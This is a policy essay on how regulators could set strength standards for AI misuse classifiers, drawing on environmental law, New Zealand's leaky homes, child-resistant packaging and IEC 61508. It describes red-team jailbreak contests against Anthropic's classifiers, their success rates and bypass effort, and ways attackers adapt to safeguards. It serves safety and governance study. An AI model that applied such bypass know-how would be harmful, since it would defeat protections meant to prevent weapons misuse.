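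Section 112 of the same Act, which covers toxic air pollutants, relies less on engineers' judgment. In an opinion available from FindLaw, a federal appeals court describes two steps. The EPA first sets a floor. For existing plants, this is the average emission limit achieved by the best-performing 12% of those for which it has data. For new plants, it is the performance of the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA then considers whether it can set a stricter "beyond the floor" limit. It considers cost only at this second step, so plants can't argue that the floor, which the cleanest plants already achieve, is too expensive.

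The floor suits an industry with many plants, but only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models. In a class with fewer than 30 plants, the law uses the best five instead of the best 12%. Suppose five companies make these models, and testers find 5, 10, 20, 40 and 125 serious vulnerabilities per million attempts on their safeguards. The floor would be their average, 40, so only the worst company would have to improve. If the regulator treated each new model as a new plant, every launch would have to match the best company's rate of 5. The legal definition of "new" would therefore affect the required standard more than any technical finding would.

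When pollution is impractical to measure, section 112 lets the EPA require a design, a piece of equipment or a working practice. Similarly, a regulator that couldn't measure a safeguard's strength could require a classifier.

### The European range and the choice within it

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive gives local authorities some choice over a plant's emission limits. The European Commission gathers governments, companies and environmental groups to agree on the best available techniques for an industry. The resulting "conclusions" usually give a range of emission levels, because the same technique works better at some plants than at others. The Commission's *Establishing best available techniques (BAT) conclusions* (2021) covers large combustion plants. Local authorities must set permit limits that keep a plant's normal emissions from exceeding the top of the range.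 If the range for some pollutant were 50 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, a permit could set the limit at 60 or 150, but ordinarily not at 200.

Authorities often chose the equivalent of 150. According to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which revised the system, setting limits at the "laxest end" had put environmental protection at risk and discouraged the best performers from going further. Authorities must now set the "strictest achievable" limit for each plant, and the operator has to analyse whether it can meet the strict end of the range. An authority can still set a limit above the range if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting the range disproportionate to the environmental benefit. It has to give its reasons in the permit and reconsider the exception at least every four years.

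| Regime | Who sets the limit | Reference point | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, best available technology | EPA, for a whole class | Best technology the class can afford | One factor among several |
| Clean Air Act, best available control technology | Permitting authority, for one plant | Largest reduction that plant can achieve | Considered case by case |
| Clean Air Act, section 112 | EPA, for a whole class | Best-performing existing plants | None in the floor, some beyond it |
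| EU Industrial Emissions Directive | Commission sets the range, local authority picks the limit | Strictest level the plant can achieve within the range | Can justify an exception |

All four normally produce a number, and the new EU text forbids authorities from prescribing a particular technology. They therefore resemble performance standards, which set a measured result and leave the method to the firm. But a best-available-technology rule bases its number on what existing methods achieve, so it can be stricter or looser than safety requires.

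### Do these rules waste money and freeze technology?

In *Reforming Environmental Law*, published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1985, Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued that best-available-technology rules waste money by demanding similar cuts from every plant in a class, even though one plant may be able to remove a ton of pollution far more cheaply than another, and a ton does more damage in some places than in others. They also argued that the rules discourage firms from developing better controls. A firm that has met its limit gains nothing by going further, and if it develops a better control, the regulator may require the firm to install it. They preferred tradable permits, which let firms that can reduce pollution cheaply make larger cuts and sell their spare allowances.

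Howard Latin's *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* objected to comparing actual rules with ideal alternatives. Tailoring a limit to each plant takes information about costs and harms that agencies rarely have, and companies can contest every estimate. A uniform standard is crude, but an agency can write it with imperfect knowledge, defend it in court and check whether firms comply.

David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) tested the claim about invention using patents for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power-plant smoke. Before 1990, new coal plants generally had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide. The 1990 law created a trading scheme that rewarded every further ton removed. Popp found that inventors patented more under the old rule, but the fixed requirement directed their work mostly toward making scrubbers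 cheaper to run. After 1990, inventions also made scrubbers remove more. This evidence covers one technology in one country, but it undercuts the strongest version of the claim that such rules freeze technology.

The argument about waste applies most strongly to weak AI models. A homework helper that can barely explain cell division poses little biological risk, and making it carry the same classifier as a frontier model would cost money for almost no benefit. But Ackerman and Stewart's remedy of tradable allowances would not work for AI safeguards, because it requires a measured quantity to trade. A monitor in a chimney can count tons of sulphur dioxide, but nobody can reliably count a classifier's misses. Few governments would sell allowances for help with biological weapons anyway. Latin's position therefore looks better for AI than for air pollution, provided that inspectors can check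 compliance cheaply. They can easily check that a company has a classifier, but finding out how well it works is much harder.

### The record of one family of classifiers

Anthropic has published enough about its classifiers to try out a rule on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two early versions, the first designed for strength. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, for prizes of up to $15,000, by getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission answered all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it wasn't usable as a product.

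The team then built a version for practical use, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on artificially generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. This is the version that refused an extra 0.38% of live traffic and added about 23% to computing costs. To choose thresholds, the team tried many combinations for its two classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks while holding false blocks under preset caps. One cap limited the increase in false blocks on longer WildChat conversations to 0.5 percentage points. A regulator could use the same procedure to derive a numerical standard from a classifier.

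A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, ending with the one they considered ready for production.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Combined classifier reading request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
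| Production version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The added running cost has fallen sharply, to less than 1% for the production version if the previous generation in this comparison added about as much as the 2025 version did. Refusals have improved less than the usual comparison of 0.38% in 2025 with 0.05% in 2026 suggests. When the team rebuilt the older design for this study and set its thresholds by the newer method, its refusal rate was only 0.073%.

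The two-stage version fits Popp's pattern. It was about as hard to break as the combined classifier and cost less than a fifth as much. The production version was cheaper still and apparently stronger, though no law required either improvement. Anthropic had its own reasons to want both, since it pays for the computing, loses customers over refusals and is embarrassed by jailbreaks. Under a rule that set a required catch rate, a company would still have reason to cut costs, but once it reached that rate it would have less reason to strengthen its classifier.

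An agency would have trouble naming the "best" row, because the production version is the strongest and the cheapest but the two-stage version refuses fewer requests. The strength figures are also uncertain. The 5.1 comes from a single serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Even if the production version were exactly as easy to break as the previous generation, testers would see a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The improvement is probably real, because tests on some 7,000 recorded attacks also favoured combining a probe with a classifier, as the production version does. But a company facing a fine for exceeding 5.1 would have good grounds to dispute the measurement.

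### A one-sentence rule for biology

A first draft for public chatbots might read:

> A developer that offers a chatbot to the public must screen it with a biology classifier at least as strong as the best one in practical use on any comparable chatbot.

Fable 5, which at launch handed nearly all biology questions to a weaker model, shows the problem with requiring the strongest safeguard in practical use. A classifier that blocks almost everything in a subject also misses very little, so Fable 5's could easily have counted as the strongest. Every comparable chatbot would then have had to stop answering questions about natural selection in giraffes. Factories rarely raise this problem, because physics and engineering limit how clean a working plant can be, whereas a classifier can always be made stricter until it blocks everything. If a regulator copied the EU's phrase "strictest achievable"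 without limiting false blocks, it would in effect ban biology from chatbots.

A better draft compares classifiers at the same false-block rate:

> A developer that offers a chatbot to the public must screen it with a biology classifier. The classifier must stop at least as many attacks as the best one in practical use on any comparable chatbot when both are set to block the same share of harmless biology questions.

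This is how Anthropic's researchers compared their systems, except that they used general conversations from WildChat. The word "biology" at the end matters because, as with Fable 5 at launch, a company can block most biology questions and still report a low rate across all its users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' added false blocks were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in general traffic. The Industrial Emissions Directive prevents a similar trick by applying limits where emissions leave the plant and disregarding any earlier dilution, so a factory can't comply by mixing its waste with clean water.

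The word "classifier" is still a weakness in the draft. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, one submission at first appeared to have beaten the safeguard completely, but the cause was an installation error that let up to 128 tokens of an answer (very roughly 100 words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged it. An inspector who checked only the classifier would have found the right one, set to the right threshold. The rule should therefore apply to the chatbot as people use it, with all its safeguards running.

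### Who decides what is "available"

The European Union defines available techniques as those developed on a scale that lets an industry use them under economically and technically viable conditions, as long as the operator can reasonably access them. Anthropic's general method might meet this definition. Sharma and colleagues published its main steps, which are to write rules describing harmful and harmless content, have a model generate examples of each, and train a classifier on them. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, which starts with a fast filter that detects whether a conversation is about biology. When two competitors have separately built similar systems, a regulator has some evidence that a third could too.

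Anthropic made the exact classifiers, however, by further training its own models, which competitors have no right to use. The probe in the production version reads the main model's internal activity, which an operator that rents a model from another company usually can't see. Sharma and colleagues also left out some details "to preserve system security". Unlike a factory's trade secrets, which are mostly useful to competitors, a classifier's can help attackers, so a regulator would have a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep them secret.

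The EU's procedure for protecting companies' confidential data depends on there being many plants. The data go to the Commission and to officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, while other participants normally see them with the names of companies and plants removed. That can work for hundreds of power stations, but with five frontier developers, anyone in the field could probably guess whose results they were reading. The regulator would have to compare the classifiers in private and publish little more than its conclusion, which outsiders would find hard to challenge.

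A regulator would also need the power to demand test results. The floor in Section 112 is based on the plants for which the EPA has data or, in small classes, could reasonably obtain it. If AI companies could choose whether to report, the company with the best safeguard could keep the standard low by withholding its results. It might instead report them, because a high standard would burden its competitors more than itself. Either way, what counts as available would depend partly on one company's commercial interest.

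### How quickly the finding would go out of date

Anthropic published its two papers twelve months apart, and by the second it had built a replacement for the older design. The 2024 directive allows up to four years of discussion for each document on best available techniques and sets a goal of reviewing each one every eight years. Once the Commission publishes its conclusions, authorities generally have another four years to update permits. If a European-style process for classifiers had begun in January 2025, its conclusions might not bind anyone until 2033.

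Even then, deadlines slip. The negotiating position in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) could give some existing plants until September 2036 to meet parts of the 2024 revision. In the United States, the Clean Water Act calls for revisions at least once a year "if appropriate", but the EPA left its 1982 limits for steam power plants largely in place until 2015.

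Delay in updating a finding about the best available technology does more harm with AI safeguards than with pollution controls. A well-maintained scrubber from 1982 removes about as much sulphur dioxide now as it did then, but a classifier from 2025 will probably stop fewer attackers each year, because they learn and share what works. A company could comply fully with an old finding while running a safeguard that anyone with the right prompt could get past.

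The draft rule partly avoids this by referring to the best classifier "in practical use", which changes without new legislation. But a developer would learn what the law required only when a competitor released something better, and might then need months to catch up. A more workable version would have the regulator publish a reference result every year, with a deadline for meeting it, and update it early if someone found a universal jailbreak. The Clean Air Act has a slower version of this process. When the EPA revises its standards for new plants, it must consider the reductions that plants already achieve beyond the current limits.

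Updating the reference would not help if the best available classifier were still too weak. Under a pure best-available-technology rule, Anthropic could have released the models it held back in November 2026 over its misuse classifiers, provided that no comparable chatbot had better ones. European law has a backstop for this problem in factories. If the best techniques would still leave the local environment below legal quality standards, the authority must impose stricter conditions, which can include limiting how much the plant operates. A similar backstop for AI would require the regulator to decide how much protection is enough, a question that best-available-technology rules were meant to avoid.

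### What adjustable levels add, and what they lose

The revised draft requires a good classifier but doesn't set its threshold. On the earlier graph of harmful requests stopped against false blocks, a developer must be on the best available curve but can choose where on it to operate. A required strength level can set that point. For a more dangerous model, the regulator could require a higher level without making a new finding about the best available technology, so the change might take days instead of years.

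Levels can also be lowered when circumstances change, but technology-based rules often make this difficult. American water law generally forbids a plant from getting weaker limits when it renews its permit. A similar ban on loosening safeguards could have prevented Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards. The EU allows looser limits in a crisis, such as a severe energy shortage, for three months, extendable once by up to three more. A regulator could apply the same time limit to temporary changes that tighten or loosen a safeguard.

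The main loss is the pressure on developers to build better classifiers. A developer ordered to run its classifier at "high" could lower the threshold on an old one, which would save the cost of research but block more of its users' harmless requests. Even Anthropic's unusable 2025 prototype would satisfy a rule that set only the level. The rule would therefore also need the comparison in the revised draft, so that a company couldn't make up for a poor classifier by blocking more harmless requests.

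A range of permitted levels would also encourage companies to choose the loosest, as many European authorities did with emission limits. The EU responded by requiring operators to analyse whether they could meet the strict end of the range. A chatbot developer can always meet the strict end technically, so it would have to justify its choice by showing how many more attacks and how many more harmless questions a stricter level would block. It would need to repeat the analysis whenever it replaced the classifier, because "medium" on the new classifier could block more attacks than "high" did on the old one.

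## Writing the rule as a performance standard

A best-available-technology rule requires a developer to match the best safeguard in use, which may still be too weak. A regulator could instead decide how much protection is enough and require that, which is called a performance standard. For example, a performance standard for car brakes would require a car to stop within a certain distance rather than require it to have disc brakes.

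The main alternative to a performance standard is a management-based rule, which requires a firm to write and follow its own risk plan. Under one such rule, each American meat plant must list the hazards at every stage of processing, pick the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point and keep records for government inspectors.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that the choice among a performance standard, prescribed equipment and a management-based rule depends on how much it costs the government to measure results and how alike the firms are. If measuring is cheap, a performance standard usually works best, because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. If measuring is expensive but the firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can study a typical firm and prescribe equipment. A management-based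 rule suits cases where the regulator can neither measure the result nor find one method that fits every firm. The regulator can measure something other than the harm itself, as long as it tracks the harm closely.

Frontier AI developers are few and build similar classifiers, but they replace those classifiers within a year or so, which is too fast for a rule that prescribes specific equipment. The choice between the other two kinds of rule depends on whether a regulator can measure a safeguard's strength at a tolerable cost.

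### New Zealand's leaking homes

Before 1991, New Zealand's building rules specified construction methods. The Building Act of that year introduced a code that set out what a building had to achieve and left builders free to find cheaper methods. Many then built Mediterranean-style homes with flush cladding, no eaves and untreated timber frames. Rain got behind the cladding, could not drain away and rotted the frames. RNZ's *Leaky homes report reveals problem is bigger* (2009) gave an official estimate of about 42,000 affected homes and a repair bill of NZ$11.3 billion. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) gives estimates ranging from 22,000 to 89,000 homes.

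The Department of Building and Housing's *New Zealand Building Code Clause E2 External Moisture* requires "adequate resistance" to moisture and walls that keep out water that could cause "undue dampness", but gives no measurable limit for either. Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) found in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* that officials had great difficulty applying such vague words. The code's clause on structural strength came with detailed criteria, so officials put more of their checking into structure and less into moisture.

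Checking was also weak. The law did not require any inspection during construction, and some councils encouraged trusted contractors to inspect themselves. Councils also judged some staff by how many building consents they issued and how quickly. According to Laxon, who published excerpts from the investigation in the *New Zealand Herald*, inspectors relied on product appraisals for new claddings, many of which drew heavily on manufacturers' own claims. Developers could choose between a council and a private certifier, and May calls the result a "race to the bottom" in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004). By the time owners discovered the rot, many of the building companies no longer existed, and local councils had to pay most of the damages.

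It is less clear that performance-based regulation caused the problem. May points out that similar claddings leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes, though the authorities there reacted before the problem became a crisis. Zuccollo and Hensen also cite Brent Layton's estimate that the change had a net cost of about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms, which a productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the new code would have covered. The estimate does not establish whether that gain occurred. New Zealand kept the basic approach when it rewrote the law in 2004, though Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the new regime as more conservative.

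An AI law that required "adequate" safeguards would have the same weakness as the moisture clause. A law that set a numerical standard for biological safeguards but required only "adequate" protection against cyberattacks might be worse in one respect, because inspectors and developers would probably concentrate on biology, as New Zealand's officials did on structure.

### Child-resistant packaging

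American law sets a measurable standard for the packaging of medicines and dangerous household products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) describes the original test. Testers gave the package to 200 children aged between three and a half and just over four, who had five minutes to open it. Testers then showed them how it opened, told them they could use their teeth, and gave them another five minutes. The package passed only if at least 85% of the children failed to open it before the demonstration and at least 80% still had not opened it by the end. At least 90% of a panel of 100 adults also had to be able to open it and, where appropriate, close it properly.

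The standard limits both misses (children who open the package) and false blocks (adults who can't). Without the adult test, a manufacturer could pass by making a package that nobody can open. A package can still pass if some children open it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* forbids the Commission to prescribe specific designs, so manufacturers can use screw caps, snap caps, blister packs or anything else that passes. It also lets them sell one size in ordinary packaging, labelled for households without young children, which is a simple form of trusted access.

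The Commission credited the law with helping to reduce childhood poisonings significantly, though 42 young children still died in 1992. It was judging its own programme, and one year's death count isn't enough to tell how many deaths the packaging prevented. There is better evidence that the measurements helped the Commission find and correct a fault in the standard. Packages could pass with the original panel of adults aged 18 to 45 and still be hard to use. Of 800 people in that age group, between 22% and 64% had difficulty with typical reclosable packages, depending on the type. Some people left the caps off or moved the contents to another container. In one study of medicines that young children had swallowed by accident, 17% had come in child-resistant packaging that was not properly secured.

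Packages that adults struggled to open were therefore leaving children less protected. The Commission responded by testing most packages on adults aged 50 to 70, who had to open the package within five minutes and then open and close it again within one minute. AI users may similarly switch to a model with weaker safeguards if a strict one keeps refusing harmless questions.

The correction took about 15 years, from the Commission's notice of possible changes in 1983 until manufacturers had to meet the new adult test in 1998. The delay did limited damage because four-year-olds were presumably no better at opening bottles in 1998 than in 1983, but people who attack AI safeguards improve much faster.

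### The case for leashes

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue that AI needs management-based rules. They compare fixed rules, including mandatory performance levels, to roadside barriers, which work only if the regulator knows where the road goes. AI has too many uses for that, and its harms are as varied. Their examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, social media feeds that showed a teenager material about suicide, and an experimental hiring tool that favoured men. No single test could cover all of these, and developers generally know more about their systems than regulators do.

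They also worry that a firm that has met a fixed standard may stop looking for trouble. Under their proposal, a firm would repeatedly identify how its system could cause harm, test it and fix what it found. They cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to adopt safety plans. They acknowledge that firms can also treat such plans as paperwork, so they want outside auditors to check the work.

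Coglianese and Crum's argument against a single performance standard for "safe AI" is strong, but it is weaker against a standard for one safeguard with one job. They accept that an AI-assisted car brake could face the same test as any other brake, and that a rule could require a chatbot to respond in a specified way to a request for self-harm instructions. They expect performance tests to be harder to apply to general-purpose models because people use these models for so many things. A biology classifier protects a general-purpose model, but it only has to decide whether an exchange is too dangerous to continue. Anthropic has repeatedly paid to measure how well its classifiers do this, so a large developer can evidently afford such tests.

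A standard still covers only the dangers that someone has thought to test for. Zuccollo and Hensen write that nobody in New Zealand had "imagined" the combination of design changes that rotted the houses, although some people had warned about individual changes. Similarly, a regulator would learn nothing about a new kind of cyberattack from a biology test. A duty to keep looking for new dangers would help, but it is hard to express as a pass mark.

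In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest starting mainly with broad principles under close supervision and adding more specific rules as knowledge improves, because specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly. They thought some requirements could already be specific in 2024. Biology classifiers are a good candidate for specific rules now, since developers have published methods for building and testing them.

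### A pass mark for the biology classifier

A performance standard for the same public chatbots might read:

> A developer that offers a chatbot to the public must ensure that the chatbot stops at least 95% of the harmful requests in the regulator's biology test and blocks at most 1% of the harmless ones.

The draft doesn't mention a classifier, so a developer could pass with any combination of safeguards. Suppose the classifier from the opening example performs as well on this test as it did there.

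| Setting | Harmful requests stopped (at least 95%) | Harmless requests blocked (at most 1%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 0.05% | Fails: too many misses |
| Medium | 90% | 0.5% | Fails: too many misses |
| High | 99% | 5% | Fails: too many false blocks |

The firm could try a threshold between medium and high. Going from medium to high multiplies false blocks by ten and divides misses by ten. If the same proportional trade-off holds in between, doubling false blocks from 0.5% to 1% would halve misses from 10% to 5%, and the firm would just pass. If the trade-off is even slightly worse near medium, no threshold will pass, and the firm will have to build a better classifier or add another safeguard.

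If the law instead required only adjustable settings, this firm would already comply. If it required the "high" setting, the firm could comply immediately, but it would then block one in 20 harmless biology questions. Under the performance standard, the firm has to find out whether its classifier is good enough. Any two firms that pass have also met the same test, whereas "high" can mean different things on different firms' filters.

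The standard doesn't require the safeguard to be adjustable, though. A firm might pass by training its model to refuse dangerous requests. If the regulator later raised the pass mark to 98%, that firm would have to retrain the model, while a firm with a good classifier might only have to move a threshold. A regulator that expects to change the pass mark therefore has a reason to require adjustable settings as well.

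A chatbot could also meet the 95% figure while answering every test request about making a virus more contagious, if those were one in 20 of the requests and it blocked the rest. The regulator could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each of the most serious subjects.

At launch, Fable 5 sent nearly all biology questions to an older model. Regulators would have to decide whether such a fallback counts as a block. If fallbacks don't count, a developer could divert every biology question and report no false blocks. If they do, the 1% limit would rule out a safety margin as wide as Fable 5's. Anthropic would have had to delay the launch or narrow the margin, and narrowing it could have pushed Fable 5 below 95%. A separate, looser limit for fallbacks would be a reasonable compromise, since a student is better off with a weaker model's answer than with none.

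### When attackers adapt

The most serious objection to this standard is that a safeguard's result on a fixed test does not predict how it will perform in use, because attackers try repeatedly and learn from refusals. At the 5% miss rate the standard allows, even an attacker who learned nothing would have a better than even chance of getting through within 14 attempts. Developers can also tune a safeguard to a test they know. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how truck manufacturers allegedly did this with engines that passed a laboratory emissions test.

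The regulator could keep the test secret, give the developer only its score, and write new requests for each round that include the jailbreaks that had appeared since the last one. But a developer that runs the test on its own servers can read the requests afterwards, so the regulator would have to use each request in only one round or test a copy of the system on its own computers.

Refreshing the test also makes scores harder to compare. If a chatbot's score falls from 96% to 92%, its safeguards may have become weaker or the new requests may be harder. The regulator could find out which by running an old, unchanged classifier on both tests. If the classifier's score drops by about the same amount, the test has probably become harder. The developer would still fail, which is fair if the harder requests reflect what attackers can now do.

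Even a fresh test is a fixed batch of requests that don't change in response to refusals. The other reply is to let people attack the safeguard and set the standard by how much effort it must withstand. The packaging test already does this in a small way, by giving children ten minutes and a demonstration. The demonstration is worth copying, because a real attacker can look up a published jailbreak. An additional clause for chatbots might read:

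> Skilled testers chosen by the regulator, who know the published jailbreaks, must be unable to find, within 500 hours of work, a method that works on more than half of the test's harmful questions.

This clause would cover the whole system. If the company closes suspicious accounts, for example, the testers would lose time opening new ones. But the drafter has to say whose hours count and whether they are averaged or totaled. Anthropic's figure of 27 hours for its old classifiers was an average for successful attackers, while its 1,700 hours for the newest system was the total for everyone who tried. A limit of 500 hours shared by 50 people gives each person ten hours, which may be too little for anyone to find a difficult jailbreak.

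Hours are also a poor unit once attackers use automated tools, because one person can start thousands of attempts and leave them running. A budget in money might stay useful for longer. If the rule gave testers $100,000 to spend on people and computing, the money would buy more attacks as tools became cheaper, and the standard would become stricter without anyone rewriting it.

Neither reply makes a pass permanent. One version of Anthropic's classifiers passed the company's own attack tests, and outside experts later broke it. An effort standard could have approved that version. Regulators should therefore also require developers to keep looking for new jailbreaks, report them and repair the safeguard within a deadline. This requirement is a management-based rule, which Coglianese and Crum call a leash, so leashes are useful even for a safeguard with a good test.

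### Comparing and combining the rules

The table compares the rules as they might apply to AI safeguards. It draws partly on May's review of research on performance-based regulation, which treats many of the expected effects as hypotheses. A required setting has its own row because it works differently from the other three.

| Rule | Flexibility for the developer | Burden of proof | Innovation | Ease of enforcement |
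|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-available-technology rule | Medium: free choice of method, but existing methods determine the target | Regulator must show that a better safeguard exists and is available | Encourages cheaper ways to comply, with less reason to go further | Medium: needs frequent new findings |
| Required setting | Low | Regulator must show that the setting was not in force | Weak: moving a threshold is cheaper than building a better classifier | Easy to check, but gives little evidence of strength |
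| Performance standard | High | Developer must pass the test | Rewards better safeguards up to the pass mark | Easy with a good test, very hard without one |
| Management-based rule | Highest | Developer must document its risks and plan; regulator must show that they are inadequate | Leaves the most room, but relies on the developer's effort | Hard: inspectors must judge the quality of a plan |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, such as when a safeguard's score rests on a single vulnerability. Under a best-available-technology rule, that uncertainty helps a developer who disputes the regulator's finding. If a performance standard requires the developer to demonstrate a pass, the same uncertainty counts against the developer, who has to pay for more testing.

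A regulator can also combine these rules, as the United States does for meat. Plants write their own safety plans, and government inspectors test samples for *Salmonella* against an enforceable standard. May reports that the government lacked the data to set a similar standard for *E. coli*, so it required plants to test for the bacteria and made the performance criteria advisory. An AI regulator could similarly enforce pass marks for biology, publish advisory targets for cybersecurity until it had a test it trusted, and require a risk plan covering everything else.

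Someone still has to act on the results. May describes a ConAgra beef plant where inspectors took no action despite repeated problems from January 2001. In the summer of 2002, after an *E. coli* outbreak, the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat.

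## Assigning strength levels to risk tiers

The draft performance standard set the same pass mark for every public chatbot, regardless of how dangerous the model was or who was using it. A regulator that wants to vary the standard has to create risk tiers and set a minimum safeguard strength for each. It must also decide what to sort into tiers, how many tiers to have, what moves a model or user between them, and which tier each one starts in.

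### What to sort

Most developers begin with what the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the components that twelve companies' policies share. These thresholds are the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need new safeguards. A model can be dangerous in one field and harmless in another, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

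A model's capability is a crude basis for setting safeguards, because people ask even the most dangerous model mostly harmless questions. Sorting by subject helps, since a model can answer freely about econometrics and cautiously about viruses. But in some subjects, a medical researcher and someone planning an attack can make the same request. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. A classifier given only the request can't reliably tell these researchers from attackers, so it helps to know who is asking and what the work is for.

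A rule that used all four criteria could become unmanageable. With three model tiers, four subjects, three kinds of user and three kinds of use, it would have to cover 108 combinations. A regulator could instead set 12 defaults, one for each combination of model tier and subject, and then list exceptions for users who have passed a check.

### How many levels

More levels let regulators match protection to danger more closely, but only if tests can distinguish the levels. Suppose a safeguard stops 95% of harmful requests on average, and a regulator tests it with 200 of them. Its score will usually fall between about 92% and 98% by chance alone. With steps at 93%, 95% and 97%, the safeguard's level would therefore depend partly on luck. Steps at 70%, 90% and 99%, like the three settings in the opening example, are far enough apart for the same test to distinguish. Current tests can probably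 support no more than three or four levels.

### What moves a model to another level

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend pairing a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, if a model's score on a virology test reaches a set value, its safeguards must stop a set share of attacks. If the company can't achieve that, it should pause development or release until it can.

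Few companies have made such definite commitments. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so they could lower their standards along with the rest of the industry without breaking their own policies. The criteria build on SaferAI's earlier work and the scoring involved judgment, so the percentages are less informative than the missing definitions.

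A company can also rewrite its policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. The revision may have improved the framework, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the company can change it just as a model approaches it. This is a good reason to put thresholds in a rule that the company can't edit.

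A new jailbreak can justify a stricter safeguard level even when the AI model hasn't changed. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broad they are and how easy they are to use. It is modelled on CVSS, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. A regulator could require a stricter level whenever a jailbreak scored above a set value. Officials and Anthropic had no such scale in June 2026, when they disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 bypass was.

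The rule should also make it harder for a model to move down a level than up. Capability test scores vary between runs, so a model near a single cut-off could change levels every time someone repeated the test. If a score of 60 moved a model up to the high level, the rule might allow it back down only once its score fell below 50. Google DeepMind (2025) takes a related precaution by applying safeguards before a model reaches the thresholds in the company's framework.

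### Where everyone starts

The default matters a great deal because most users will never apply for an exception. The regulator also has to choose a level for a new model before the model has any record in public use.

A strict default makes sense where failing to catch a harmful request could be catastrophic, which was Anthropic's reason for blocking almost all biology at Fable 5's launch. It also gives developers a reason to share their test results, since good results can get them a looser level. Under a loose default, a developer with bad results would do better to withhold them. But a strict default in every subject would block many harmless requests for little gain, so the default should be strict only in subjects where the model has shown dangerous ability or has not yet been tested.

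### What older scales fix

Laboratories, chemical plants and nuclear sites have used scales like this for decades, and each fixes something different.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health describe four biosafety levels for laboratories, each a set of practices, equipment and building features. At level 1, students can work with harmless microbes on an open bench. Level 2 restricts access and adds cabinets that protect workers from splashes and airborne droplets. Level 3, for microbes such as the tuberculosis bacterium that can cause serious disease when inhaled, adds self-closing double doors and ventilation that draws air into the laboratory. Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, adds full-body suits with their own air supply or completely enclosed cabinets. The level depends on the work as well as the microbe. Growing tuberculosis bacteria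 generally calls for level 3, but laboratories can do some work on patients' samples at level 2 if it doesn't release droplets into the air.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It defines four safety integrity levels by the result a system must achieve, and each level is a range of failure rates.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed (systems that rarely have to act) | Dangerous failures per hour (systems in frequent or constant use) |
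|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers can work out which level they need from how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without a shutdown system, and its owner can accept one overflow in 5,000 years. The system may then fail at most once in 500 times it has to act, which puts it in level 2.

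The classifier from the opening example would score low on this scale. Its medium setting, which misses 10% of harmful requests, falls just short of level 1, and its high setting, which misses 1%, reaches only level 1. Demonstrating a higher level would also take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a safeguard misses fewer than one harmful request in 100, testers would need to try about 300 harmful requests without a miss. For one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000.

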